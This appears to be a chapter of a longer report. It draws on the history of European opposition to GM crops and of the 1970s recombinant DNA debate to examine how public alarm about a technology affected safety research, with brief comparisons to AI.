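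*The GMO case in France* (Kuntz, 2014) describes in detail what followed in Europe's leading farming country. Kuntz is a plant biologist at a public research body and a fierce defender of the crops, so his dates are more dependable than his judgments of his opponents. In his view, French ministers also had an earlier scandal in mind. In the mid-1980s, doctors had knowingly given haemophiliacs blood products contaminated with HIV, and a former prime minister and two other former ministers later stood trial over it. After that, few French politicians wanted to defend a product that newspapers called dangerous.

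Greenpeace, a small-farmers' union called the Confédération Paysanne, consumer groups and opponents of globalisation warned that GM crops could harm health, contribute to antibiotic resistance, spread genes to wild plants and give seed companies more power over farmers. Few claimed that the crops could kill very large numbers of people. The European case is therefore better evidence of what happens after a technology is stigmatised than of whether warnings of catastrophe will cause the stigma.

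The French government had supported GM crops, but it changed course in early 1997. In December 1996 the European Commission, on French advice, had approved an insect-resistant maize called Bt-176. In February 1997 Prime Minister Alain Juppé refused to let French farmers grow it, against the opinion of the state's risk assessors. Their chairman, the geneticist Axel Kahn, resigned the next day. A new government allowed farmers to grow the maize that November. Ten months later France's highest administrative court suspended that permission, after Greenpeace argued that nobody had assessed the risk from an antibiotic-resistance gene in the plant.

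People who had time to study the subject were calmer. In June 1998, a French parliamentary office trained a panel of 14 lay people and had them question experts for two days. The panel did not oppose GM crops on principle, but asked for clear rules, legal liability and independent risk assessment.

Retailers gave up on the crops at about the same time. A labelled GM tomato purée went on sale in British supermarkets in 1996 and sold well at first. In 1998 the frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and the larger British chains followed in 1999. In France the supermarket chain Carrefour made "GMO-free" a selling point, and it sat on the original board of CRIIGEN, a research group critical of the crops. EU law later required labels on all food made from GM plants. Regulators have approved over 60 GM crops for import, according to *Public Acceptance of Plant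 Biotechnology and GM Crops*, but shoppers in most EU countries find almost no food with the label.

The EU stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998, although no law required this. In June 1999 a group of environment ministers, led by France's and Greece's, agreed to block every application until the EU had stricter rules on safety, labelling and tracing. Approvals resumed in 2004. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the halt had been illegal.

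The EU's own opinion polls show how far support for GM food fell. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, reports that 50% of respondents supported its development in 1996, 39% in 1999 and 26% in 2010 (by which time the EU had grown from 15 countries to 27). In another series of polls, the share who worried about GM ingredients was 63% in 2005, 66% in 2010 and only 27% in 2019. Some Europeans have become more accepting, but the drop is weaker evidence of this than Ichim takes it to be, because the question changed. In 2010 the pollsters asked how worried people were about each risk on a list, while in 2019 they asked people to pick the topics that concerned them most, which lowers the share for any single topic.

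### Fewer field trials and fewer companies

A GM plant takes eight to twelve years to develop. Breeders begin in the laboratory and then grow the plant outdoors in small plots. In the EU, they must notify the national authority before planting outdoors. These notifications are the best available measure of research on GM crops, but a rough one, because a single notification can cover several sites and years, and some of the trials never take place.

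The counts below come from *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004), the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008), and Ichim.

| Year | Field-trial notifications in the EU | Count by |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 264 | European Commission |
| 2001 | 61 (plants only) | Lheureux and Menrad |
| 2002 | 56 | European Commission |
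| 2007 | 111 | European Commission |
| 2014–2018 | about 10 a year | Ichim |

While the number of trials in Europe collapsed, the number in the United States kept rising and peaked at 1,141 in 2002. The totals aren't comparable, because Americans must file a new notification every year and most Europeans don't have to, but that difference can't explain why the trends went in opposite directions.

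Lheureux and Menrad attribute the first decline, of 76% between 1998 and 2001, mainly to the halt in approvals. A company has little reason to test a plant it cannot sell. Times Higher Education's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* (2003) describes a survey for the Commission that supports this explanation. About 22% of respondents named legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling GM research projects, and the researchers concluded that legal uncertainty was the chief cause of the decline.

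Trials recovered after approvals resumed, though less than the table suggests, since 31 of the notifications in 2007 came from countries that had joined the EU in 2004 or later. Trials then fell again, by 89% in eight years according to Ichim. The remaining trials were also less ambitious. Researchers submitted 41 applications in the first five months of 2012, 30 of them from Spain, according to WATTAgNet's *EU researching fewer new genetically modified plants* (2012). Only ten of the 41 were for developing plants with new or improved traits. The halt on approvals had ended years before, so the second decline must have had another cause. National bans on growing the crops are a likely one, since they again removed the prospect of a market.

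In April 2002 Philippe Busquin, the EU's research commissioner, said that some leading firms had already closed their European research sites and that others were thinking of moving abroad (Times Higher Education, *Destruction of experimental GMO field trials is unacceptable, says Busquin*, 2002). At the end of that year the Belgian biotechnology industry voluntarily stopped its trials to alarm the government into writing a clear policy (Belgian Biosafety Server, *Notification of field trials with GM plants in Belgium*).

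The best-known departure came in January 2012, when the German chemical company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina. It also stopped selling its Amflora potato, one of only two GM crops that the EU allowed farmers to grow. *Biotech's 10 Biggest PR Disasters of 2012* (2012), a gleeful list by the campaign group GMWatch, lists the move first and quotes BASF's explanation that it faced opposition "from the majority of consumers, farmers and politicians."

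European hostility did little to hold back GM crops worldwide and mostly moved their development to other continents. Farmers planted 191.7 million hectares of GM crops in 2018, over a hundred times the area planted in 1996, and only 0.06% of that land was in the EU.

Public researchers could not relocate so easily. Research institutes submitted around half of European notifications just after the new rules of 2002 took effect, but only 15% in 2007, while large companies' share rose from about 35% to almost 80%. The Commission's study suggests several reasons, including the cost of meeting the regulations and guarding against vandals. It warns that eventually only multinationals might be able to afford field trials.

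But institutes had submitted only 16% of notifications in the 1990s as well. Their share was unusually high around 2002 because companies had stopped applying, then returned to normal. The number of notifications from institutes did fall, from roughly 25 a year in the 1990s to about 17 in 2007. This drop was smaller than the percentages imply, but the worst losses came later.

INRA, France's national agricultural institute, ran the country's last field trial of a genetically modified crop, poplar trees. It asked to extend the trial in 2013, but the agriculture minister did not answer and the trial ended. Nobody has applied to run another since, according to *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* (Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues, 2024), which Kuntz co-wrote. French researchers moved trials to Britain and Argentina. In Italy, governments and companies gradually cut their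 funding for biotech crops to nothing because supporting the work had become politically awkward. *The history of GM crops in Italy* mentions in passing that fear of protests blocked trials even in the Netherlands, where the government favored the crops. Nobody seems to have measured how many students avoided the field as a result.

### Attacks on safety trials

Scientists also use outdoor plots to test whether a GM plant harms insects, passes genes to its wild relatives or grows differently from non-GM varieties. Lheureux and Menrad call the results a core part of the evidence regulators use to judge safety. Breeders and safety researchers often share a plot, so anyone who uproots the plants stops the work of both.

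French activists destroyed a Monsanto rapeseed trial in June 1997 and began attacking public research two years later. In 2001 a Paris court told the agriculture ministry to disclose where trials had taken place. The ministry then began routinely publishing the sites, and Kuntz blames this for the destruction that followed year after year. Activists had asked for openness, reasonably arguing that people should know what grows near them, but without police protection, publishing the sites also helped anyone who wanted to destroy the crops find them.

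Several hundred "volunteer reapers" destroyed two maize trials in France in August 2004 (Times Higher Education, *French research heads condemn destruction of GM crop trials*, 2004). The heads of four public research organisations condemned the destruction in a joint statement (Calabre, Guillou and colleagues, *Four public research organisation chiefs condemn the destruction of GMO crops*). They argued that field trials are the last step in checking results from greenhouses and mathematical models, and that France needed the trials to address the fears GM crops had raised.

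By July 2010 Kuntz had listed more than 70 acts of vandalism against academic or government research on GM organisms in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland. ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010) summarised the list and added that most targets were field tests designed to assess safety. ISAAA promotes GM crops, and both it and Kuntz had reason to emphasise that vandals were attacking safety research.

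This doesn't show that activists preferred to attack safety research. Kuntz left out attacks on company trials, and much of the public research on the crops concerned safety because governments were paying for that work. Activists who chose public plots at random would have hit many safety trials. The result for the researchers was the same, but whether activists targeted safety research matters for predicting what a hostile public will attack. Safety researchers seem to have suffered because they grew crops that activists opposed, outdoors and at published addresses.

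The clearest loss came in July 2011, when masked attackers destroyed GM potatoes and wheat at trial sites in Gross Lüsewitz, near Rostock, and Üplingen, in Saxony-Anhalt. They overpowered the guards at the sites on two nights. At one site they carried bats and pepper spray, and at the other they took the guard's phone, stabbed his tyres and dazzled him with headlights. The attacks caused hundreds of thousands of euros in damage, according to Farming Monthly's *Field trials with GM potatoes and wheat destroyed*.

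Part of the destroyed crop belonged to BioOK, a project of universities and small companies with funding from the German research ministry. BioOK was developing an integrated system of tests to replace the many slow, separate analyses used in risk assessment. Inge Broer of the University of Rostock, a partner in the project, said approval of a GM crop took up to ten years and cost over €10 million, which only large corporations could pay. Cheaper tests would have let smaller breeders compete. Her side thought the attack made no sense, because opponents of GM crops complain above all about the dominance of large corporations.

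The attacks made more sense to people who wanted no GM plants in German fields, because the research would have made approval faster and cheaper, which would have put more of them there. Kerstin Schmidt, who led the project, gave a simpler explanation in Discover's *Seeds of Conflict*, saying that the attackers chose publicly funded trials "to weaken research in Germany."

The number of field trials in Germany fell from 80 in 2007 to 16 in 2011. Vandals destroyed about half of the country's trials in 2009 and had destroyed six of the 16 by July 2011. A spokeswoman for the Green Party said she could understand the attackers' motives but that destroying crops was counter-productive.

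### Guards, fences and stakeholder groups

Switzerland kept its safety trials going, at a high price. In 2008 more than 30 masked activists threatened researchers at the Reckenholz research station in Zurich and destroyed about 30% of the plants in a trial. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues later worked out what public opposition and regulation had added to the cost of Swiss field trials. In an article published in 2011 they estimated that for every euro spent on the research itself, another 78 cents went on security, 31 cents on biosafety measures and 17 cents on government supervision, so that a euro's worth of research cost

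1 + 0.78 + 0.31 + 0.17 = €2.26.

About 35% of the money went to security. Without that expense, the same budget would have paid for about 50% more research (2.26 / 1.48 ≈ 1.53).

The government responded by setting up a protected site at Reckenholz with fences, an alarm and round-the-clock guards. It was expected to cost €600,000 a year, and researchers could use it without paying for their own security, according to *Fighting GM crop vandalism with a government-protected research site* (2013). Jörg Romeis, who worked at the station, proposed it as a model for other European countries. He and his colleagues thought vandalism and its costs were a major factor in the decline of European GM research. That may be true of public trials in the late 2000s, but it explains the first collapse less well, because companies had strong reasons to stop in 1999 even without vandalism.

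In 2005, Swiss voters approved a temporary ban on growing GM crops, which politicians renewed several times. The ban did not cover research. Ricroch and colleagues found Swiss trials of barley, maize and wheat on fenced sites in 2022 and 2023, when France and Germany had none. Safety research can evidently continue despite strong public hostility to a technology, and even a national ban on its use, if the law exempts the research and the state pays to guard it.

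French researchers tried to win over their opponents instead. At Colmar, in Alsace, INRA planted GM vines meant to resist a virus and ran the trial with a local committee that included opponents of GM crops. Vandals destroyed the vines anyway. INRA replanted them, and in August 2010 a group of 65 activists, only one of them a winegrower, tore them out too thoroughly for them to be grafted again. *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*, an account from the project's own side, concludes that a few people will always refuse to talk, but also raises the possibility that the violence was a demand to be heard in some other way. INRA gave up the research. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted 54 activists because, it ruled, the state had misjudged the trial's risks when authorising it.

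Britain used police and a fence to protect a trial of GM wheat at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London. Vandals had damaged GM trials there in the late 1990s, and in 2012 campaigners announced that they would "decontaminate" the new one. In *How to eat an idea*, a researcher who was there describes how disturbing the threat was. The protesters were kept out and the trial went ahead, though security cost more than the research. The wheat gave off a chemical that aphids use as an alarm signal, which in the laboratory had repelled aphids and attracted the wasps that prey on them. In the field, the wheat failed to repel aphids. Without the trial, supporters of the wheat would have kept citing the laboratory results.

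Stigma also spread to one method for making GM crops safer. A plant that cannot reproduce cannot pass its genes to wild relatives, and the French citizens' panel of 1998 had recommended research on sterile GM plants for some cases. But seed companies promoted the technique mainly as a way to protect their patents, since farmers would have to buy new seed each year. Campaigners named it "Terminator", and companies never brought it to market. *A bumpy road ahead for genetic biocontainment* suggests that the episode may also have put industry off newer forms of genetic containment. The companies deserve part of the blame, because they had presented a safety measure as a commercial one.

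### More money for biosafety research

While field trials disappeared, the EU spent more on studying whether GM organisms were safe. It spent about €70 million on 81 projects between 1985 and 2000, according to CORDIS's *Commission presents GMO research projects*. Between 2001 and 2010 it spent about €200 million on 50 larger projects involving more than 400 research groups, according to the European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010), which puts the total since 1982 at over €300 million. Average yearly spending thus rose from under €5 million to about €20 million, without adjusting for inflation.

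The total for the 2000s includes work that few people would call safety research. Nine of the 50 projects concerned new materials, fuels and medicines from plants, such as rubber, vaccines and fast-growing poplars. Others tried to breed rice that resists fungi or wheat that needs less fertiliser, and a few studied public opinion or trained young scientists to talk about biotechnology. Even if we subtract a generous amount for these projects, spending on safety rose a great deal.

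Public alarm probably accounts for part of the increase, though the EU's whole research budget was also growing. Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, the research commissioner in 2010, wrote that the programme had begun 25 years earlier in response to the concerns of policymakers and the public. The programme therefore began a decade before the soybeans arrived, so the later campaigns cannot have started it. But the Commission probably would not have funded so many studies of gene flow, soil life and rat diets if Europeans had accepted the crops as readily as Americans did.

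One alarming claim led directly to new safety studies. In 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, the scientific leader of CRIIGEN, published an experiment that linked a GM maize to tumours in rats. The journal retracted the article the next year because he had used too few animals to support any conclusion. The EU and the French government had already agreed to fund larger feeding studies, which found no harm.

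In the terms of the earlier worked example, commercial development in Europe fell steeply and spending on safety rose. Both changes should have been good for safety, but the two measures of safety research moved in opposite directions because laboratories and offices were easier to protect than fields. A scientist could easily get a grant to study a GM crop's effects but have great difficulty planting it.

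### Whether governments used the findings

The main conclusion of the Commission's 2010 review, drawn from more than 130 projects over 25 years, was that GM organisms are "not per se more risky" than the products of conventional plant breeding. This applies to the technique in general and does not establish that every GM crop is safe. Later studies of Bt-176 maize, for example, found that its pollen posed a higher risk to monarch butterflies than pollen from most other insect-resistant maize.

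The verdict on the technique had little effect on what European farmers could grow. France banned MON810, an insect-resistant maize from Monsanto, in 2008. The European Food Safety Authority rejected France's reasons that year, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice and France's highest administrative court both ruled against the ban. The French government issued a new ban in 2012, the same French court cancelled it in 2013, and parliament passed a law against growing any GM maize in 2014. In 2015 the EU allowed member states to prohibit GM crops on their own territory for reasons unrelated to safety.

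Safety assessments had more influence on decisions about imports than on decisions about cultivation. By 2018 the EU had approved GM plants 99 times for food and 100 times for animal feed, but only three times for cultivation. European farmers kept feeding their animals large quantities of imported GM crops that they were not allowed to grow.

Britain provides the best example of safety research that changed policy. From 1999 the government paid for trials on working farms to compare wildlife in fields of weedkiller-resistant GM crops with wildlife in ordinary fields. That July, Greenpeace activists, including the group's British director, cut down maize at one of the sites, and a jury later acquitted them. Enough sites survived for the trials to produce results, which were published in 2003. There were fewer weeds, seeds, bees and butterflies in the GM beet and rapeseed than in the ordinary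 crops, because the weedkiller worked so well, but there was more wildlife in the GM maize. In 2004 the government opposed the beet and rapeseed and approved the maize with conditions. The company behind the maize then withdrew it.

The British trials addressed a narrow question that both sides accepted as relevant, but the wider European dispute was only partly about risk. Dominique Voynet, the Green environment minister who had pushed for the halt in approvals, told French legislators in 2000 that she did not think health or the environment was the main problem. She cared more about farmers' independence from large food companies. In a public debate in 2002, someone asked Bruno Rebelle of Greenpeace why his organisation feared GM organisms. "We are not afraid of GMOs," he replied, and explained that they might suit a kind of society that Greenpeace did not want, an objection that feeding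 studies could not have answered.

Scientists who reported reassuring results also became targets. In December 2002 the French Academy of Sciences found no objective reason to prolong the halt. Opponents accused the scientists who wrote the report of ties to industry. Roland Douce, who had coordinated it, received intimidating letters and a death threat.

The campaigners came to little harm. José Bové, who led many of the French attacks, served a few weeks in jail and later won a seat in the European Parliament. Most of the people who warned about GM crops did not make a living from studying them, so they lost nothing when the trials stopped. AI is different because many of the people who warn of catastrophe also do the safety research.

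### Other reasons for the rejection

The crops might have failed in Europe even without a campaign against them, because they offered shoppers very little. Of the traits tested in European field trials between 1991 and 2001, 77% helped the grower, mostly against weeds and pests, and only 18% changed the product people would eat or use. Europeans strongly supported medical uses of the same technology. In 2010, 55% of them approved of apples with genes from other apples or close relatives, and 33% approved of apples with genes from elsewhere. These distinctions suggest that Europeans were not simply panicking about genes, though their preference between the apples may have as much to do with what feels natural as with benefit.

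Protectionism is a less convincing explanation. American exporters suspected Europeans of protecting their own farmers, and the halt did keep out some American maize. But a protectionist government would have blocked imported GM feed and let its own farmers grow GM crops, and European governments did roughly the opposite. Commercial interests had a subtler influence, since Carrefour and the organic trade could use the absence of GM ingredients as a selling point. Switzerland turned towards sustainable farming in the late 1990s, and within 20 years organic farming had grown from 2% to 16% of arable land, according to *Towards social acceptability of genome-edited plants in industrialised countries*. GM crops became a symbol of the industrial farming that the Swiss were leaving behind.

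The comparison with the United States is the best evidence of how much the campaigns themselves mattered. American activists gave many of the same warnings about the same crops, but American farmers still planted them widely. Europe had also been through BSE, and people remembered that officials had been confidently wrong about it. The warnings probably directed this distrust at the crops and determined when and how governments acted. They would probably have achieved much less if people had wanted the technology or believed the regulators.

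Critics of the crops also had some reasonable arguments. In May 2000 the French government learned that farmers had unknowingly planted 600 hectares with seed that contained some GM rapeseed, and a month later it confirmed traces of GM maize on about 3,000 hectares. These cases disproved any claim that GM and ordinary crops would stay separate. Organic farmers who sell to customers who refuse GM food bear the cost of such mixing, whether or not it harms anyone's health. It was also reasonable to object to patents on seed, or to ask why the public should accept even a small risk for the benefit of chemical companies.

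Many critics also wanted more safety research. In a briefing on field trials of gene-edited plants, Testbiotech (2026), a German institute critical of genetic engineering, complains that deregulation has removed formal approval for such trials and left civil society with hardly any information about them. It adds that EU countries assess the trials' risks differently. These are demands for better evidence. Testbiotech and the men with bats at Gross Lüsewitz both oppose GM crops, but they are different kinds of opponents, and it would be a mistake to hold one responsible for the acts of the other.

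Officials remembered the episode long afterwards, and those who promoted nanotechnology in the 2000s feared "another GM".

### Gene editing and the law of 2026

Gene editing changes a plant's existing DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. The best-known tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012. Its users hoped to escape the reputation of older genetic modification, but in July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the same law as other GM crops. Ricroch and colleagues counted 187 field trials of GM and gene-edited plants worldwide in 2022 and 2023. Of these, 31 were in Europe, including several in Britain and Switzerland, which are outside the EU.

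Italy had not held a trial for about two decades when its politicians voted unanimously in June 2023 to allow tests of the new techniques. In May 2024 scientists from the University of Milan planted 200 seedlings of a risotto rice edited to resist blast, a fungus that can destroy half a crop. Vandals destroyed the plot in June. That autumn researchers at the University of Verona planted Chardonnay vines edited to resist downy mildew, and vandals destroyed them in February 2025. Öko-Progressives Netzwerk's *Vandalism and destruction of agricultural research*, a statement by a German association that supports the technology, objects that opponents demand field evidence and then sabotage attempts to collect it. The Italian trials mainly tested whether the plants resisted disease, so they were more crop development than safety research. However, resistant vines would need less fungicide, and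 many environmentalists want fungicide use to fall.

By then politicians were moving the other way. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament passed a law on "new genomic techniques", the EU's term for gene editing and related methods, according to the Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). The law treats plants as ordinary once officials have verified that their changes are limited in number and could also have come from conventional breeding. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the GM rules, which require a risk assessment and an authorisation before sale. Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, the two traits at the centre of the original dispute, could not be treated as ordinary plants, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost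 innovation*.

*Update on gene editing in agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists the limits of the reform. Organic farmers are not allowed to use gene-edited plants, disputes over patents continue, and edited farm animals and microbes get no easier route to market. Conventional GM crops are still regulated as before. The law helped gene-edited plants by separating them from conventional GM crops, but it did nothing to reduce the stigma attached to the older crops.

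The change owes something to safety research. The law judges a plant by its final genetic make-up instead of the method that produced it, which agrees with what the Commission's review had found 16 years earlier. But when the law passed, Jessica Polfjärd, who steered it through Parliament, spoke mostly of competitiveness and food security. Governments seem to have acted on the findings only once they had other reasons to do so.

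In EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), critics accused Parliament of failing farmers, consumers and breeders. Opponents have also gone to court. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports two actions that the EU's courts made public in September 2026, one by the Slovak government and one by a German association of organic breeders with others. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* describes a challenge by a coalition that argues the edited plants can harm health, the environment and GM-free food businesses. England loosened its own rules in 2023, and a High Court judge has since ruled against ministers over them. Case's *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (October 2026) reported that a hearing in November would consider what had to change.

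If the EU law survives, it will apply from 2028. Breeders of plants in the first category will then have to show that the genetic changes are small enough to qualify, but they will not need a safety trial before selling the seed. The law may revive crop development in Europe without bringing back much of the field research on safety that years of hostility drove away.

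## Recombinant DNA in the 1970s

The technique behind GM crops came from a few Californian laboratories in the early 1970s, and the biologists who used it were the first to warn about it. They paused some of their own experiments, wrote safety rules and asked for research into the dangers. Most of the public alarm that followed was directed at them. This case resembles AI more closely than GM crops do in that the warnings came from people working with the technology.

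### Gene-splicing and the first objection

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1972 researchers in San Francisco and at Stanford found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which cling to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. A biologist can use the enzyme to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and splice in a foreign gene. The plasmid, once back in a bacterium, multiplies as the bacterium divides, and a flask soon holds billions of copies of the gene.

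Recombinant DNA experiments usually used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, an instructor at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard that Paul Berg's group at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. He telephoned Berg to object. According to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022), he and a colleague also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment.

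By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had made gene-splicing much easier. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair, describes scientists phoning Berg for materials to use in what he called "some kind of horror experiment". He asked if they had thought about the dangers and found that they hadn't.

### The Berg letter and Asilomar

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". In the same one-page statement,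 they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee that would oversee experiments to measure the danger.

Many scientists protested the pause, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to end it. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. These ranged from lab coats and no eating at the bench for the safest experiments to air locks, filtered air and a shower on the way out for the riskiest.

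The meeting's most original idea was biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) also listed experiments that nobody should do yet, such as copying toxin genes. They wanted high priority for research on whether laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and noted that molecular biologists did not generally do such research. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the letter seven months earlier.

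The NIH issued detailed guidelines based on the statement in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria of which only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. If someone spilled a millilitre of dense culture, which holds about a billion bacteria, around ten would survive.

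### What public alarm added

The organisers had hoped Asilomar would reassure people. Instead, newspapers that had paid little attention to gene-splicing began printing frightening headlines, according to TIME's *Doomsday* (1977). The biochemist Erwin Chargaff joked that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade."

The first political fight broke out in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, an old enemy of the university, talked about Frankenstein and incurable diseases. The city council held a crowded hearing on the day the NIH issued its guidelines. Two weeks later it imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it. The council also appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. After more than 100 hours of testimony, the board recommended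 letting the research continue, and in February 1977 Cambridge wrote the NIH guidelines into local law with few changes.

Some members of Congress wanted to go further than the guidelines. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed punishing breaches with prison and fines of up to $50,000. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills, but none passed. Scientists lobbied hard against Kennedy's bill, the feared accidents had not happened, and Kennedy withdrew his support.

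Scientists had thus asked for most of the restrictions that held back research. The pause applied worldwide and the guidelines covered every laboratory with NIH money, while the Cambridge moratorium affected one city for about seven months. But the alarm may have kept the guidelines strict for longer. In 1977, experts at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that anyone was unlikely to turn K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, into a dangerous gut bacterium by accident. The NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978 (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Donald Fredrickson was the NIH's director at the time, and easing the rules while Congress was debating tougher ones would have been awkward for him.

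The alarm also took up leading researchers' time. Berg travelled the country speaking to city councils and university boards, and had little time left for experiments. In a letter to a senator, he called the whole exercise "nightmarish and disastrous".

### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two virologists at the NIH, led the best-known safety tests. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. Tiny doses can infect mice, which made the animals sensitive detectors of the virus. The researchers planned to splice polyoma DNA into *E. coli*, give the bacteria to mice, and see if the mice became infected. Infection would mean that a gut bacterium could in principle carry a cancer virus.

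Berg and the other signatories had asked for research of this kind in 1974. But they had also asked everyone to postpone experiments that joined DNA from a tumour virus to DNA that copies itself in bacteria, as the polyoma test did. Fredrickson describes the same problem at Asilomar, where the experiments that could measure the danger seemed too dangerous to do.

The 1976 guidelines offered a solution, but it required a P4 laboratory. According to TIME's *Science: Leakproof Lab*, the NIH spent $250,000 converting a building at Fort Detrick, the army's former germ-warfare centre in Maryland, into the first P4 laboratory it certified. In early 1977, TIME expected "worst case" tests to begin that summer.

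On 31 May a lawyer named Ferdinand Mack sued to stop the experiment on behalf of a small child who lived nearby. According to the ruling, published in Environmental Law Reporter as *Mack v. Califano* (1978), the two sides agreed in July to suspend the case until the government had finished an environmental impact statement, which it did in November. On 23 February 1978 the judge refused to block the experiment, partly because a delay would hold up important scientific information. The government argued that Mack's expert witnesses had wrongly assumed the researchers would use a common strain of *E. coli*, when the researchers had chosen one designed to die outside the laboratory.

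The lawsuit therefore delayed the test by nine months at most, and by less if the laboratory was not ready in the summer of 1977. More than four and a half years passed between the Berg letter and the first published results. Most of that time went to the scientists' own pause, to designing the test and to preparing a secure building.

*Science* published the main results in 1979. Mice did not generally become infected when researchers fed them bacteria carrying polyoma DNA or injected them with it. The exceptions followed injections of material containing two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end, and even this material was far less infectious than the virus itself.

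A companion study helps to explain why. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, tested the viral DNA without any bacteria. When injected into mice, the DNA was between 10,000 and 100,000 times less efficient at causing infection than whole virus particles. A typical infective dose of injected DNA was between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate micrograms of it, at least a thousand times as much, stayed healthy. This was reassuring for laboratory workers, who then still sucked liquids into glass tubes by mouth and sometimes swallowed a little.

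An opinion piece in Grist reports criticism by the historian Susan Wright, who found the transcript of a 1976 meeting at which NIH virologists discussed how to design the test. Some admitted that a hardier bacterium would make better scientific sense, but they feared that an alarming result would bring more regulation. "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology," one of them said. The group chose a weakened strain.

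*Grist* calls this fudging and adds that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. In fact, *Science* published the infection results along with the rest. The charge of fudging has more merit. Using weakened bacteria was a fair way to test whether experiments under the NIH's rules were safe, but it couldn't show that hardier strains were safe too. If the transcript is a good guide to the virologists' motives, fear of a public reaction made the field's most famous safety experiment less informative than it could have been. That loss of information was probably worse than a nine-month delay.

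The polyoma results also had less influence on the rules than their fame suggests. The NIH first relaxed its guidelines before the papers came out. It already had the Falmouth experts' conclusions and over 250 gene-splicing studies that had harmed nobody. The papers came out in time for the larger change of January 1980, which put nearly all experiments at the lowest level of concern. By then the NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects. It made the guidelines voluntary the following year.

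Even so, the warnings led to much of this safety research. Before 1974, hardly anyone had studied what happens to laboratory bacteria once they escape. Afterwards, the NIH funded a continuing programme to assess the risks, and European governments built their own facilities. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a containment laboratory in Heidelberg completed in November 1977, about a year before the American rules began to loosen.

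### Regret, and the case for having spoken

Watson regretted the letter almost at once. He thought himself a "jackass" for signing it, and in 1977 he called the affair a "tactical mistake" by scientists who had frightened themselves. When a television interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he would do it again, he said he didn't know. In February 1978 he drafted a new statement saying that experience had greatly changed his assessment of the risks, but he never published it because the bills in Congress were already failing.

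David Baltimore, who also signed the letter, took the opposite view. "Things would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did," he told *Distillations* decades later. Berg came to be proud of Asilomar. The National Library of Medicine also credits the scientists' caution with calming the public.

Nobody can test Baltimore's claim directly, because no similar country developed gene-splicing without public warnings from scientists. But the public was uneasy before the scientists spoke. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, finds that "human genetic engineering" was already a familiar and sinister phrase by 1973. Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain*, a bestseller about a deadly microbe, had appeared in 1969. Science reporters were also covering the hazards before the Berg letter. If the biologists had said nothing, a journalist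 or a dissident colleague would probably have raised the alarm, and the biologists would have looked as if they had hidden something.

Watson was right that the letter frightened people. A mayor who wants to know whether an experiment is dangerous will reasonably take notice when the scientists doing it stop. But the damage did not last. On one day in October 1980, Berg learned that he had won a Nobel Prize, and Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded to exploit gene-splicing, went public and doubled in value. Cambridge became one of the world's centres of biotechnology.

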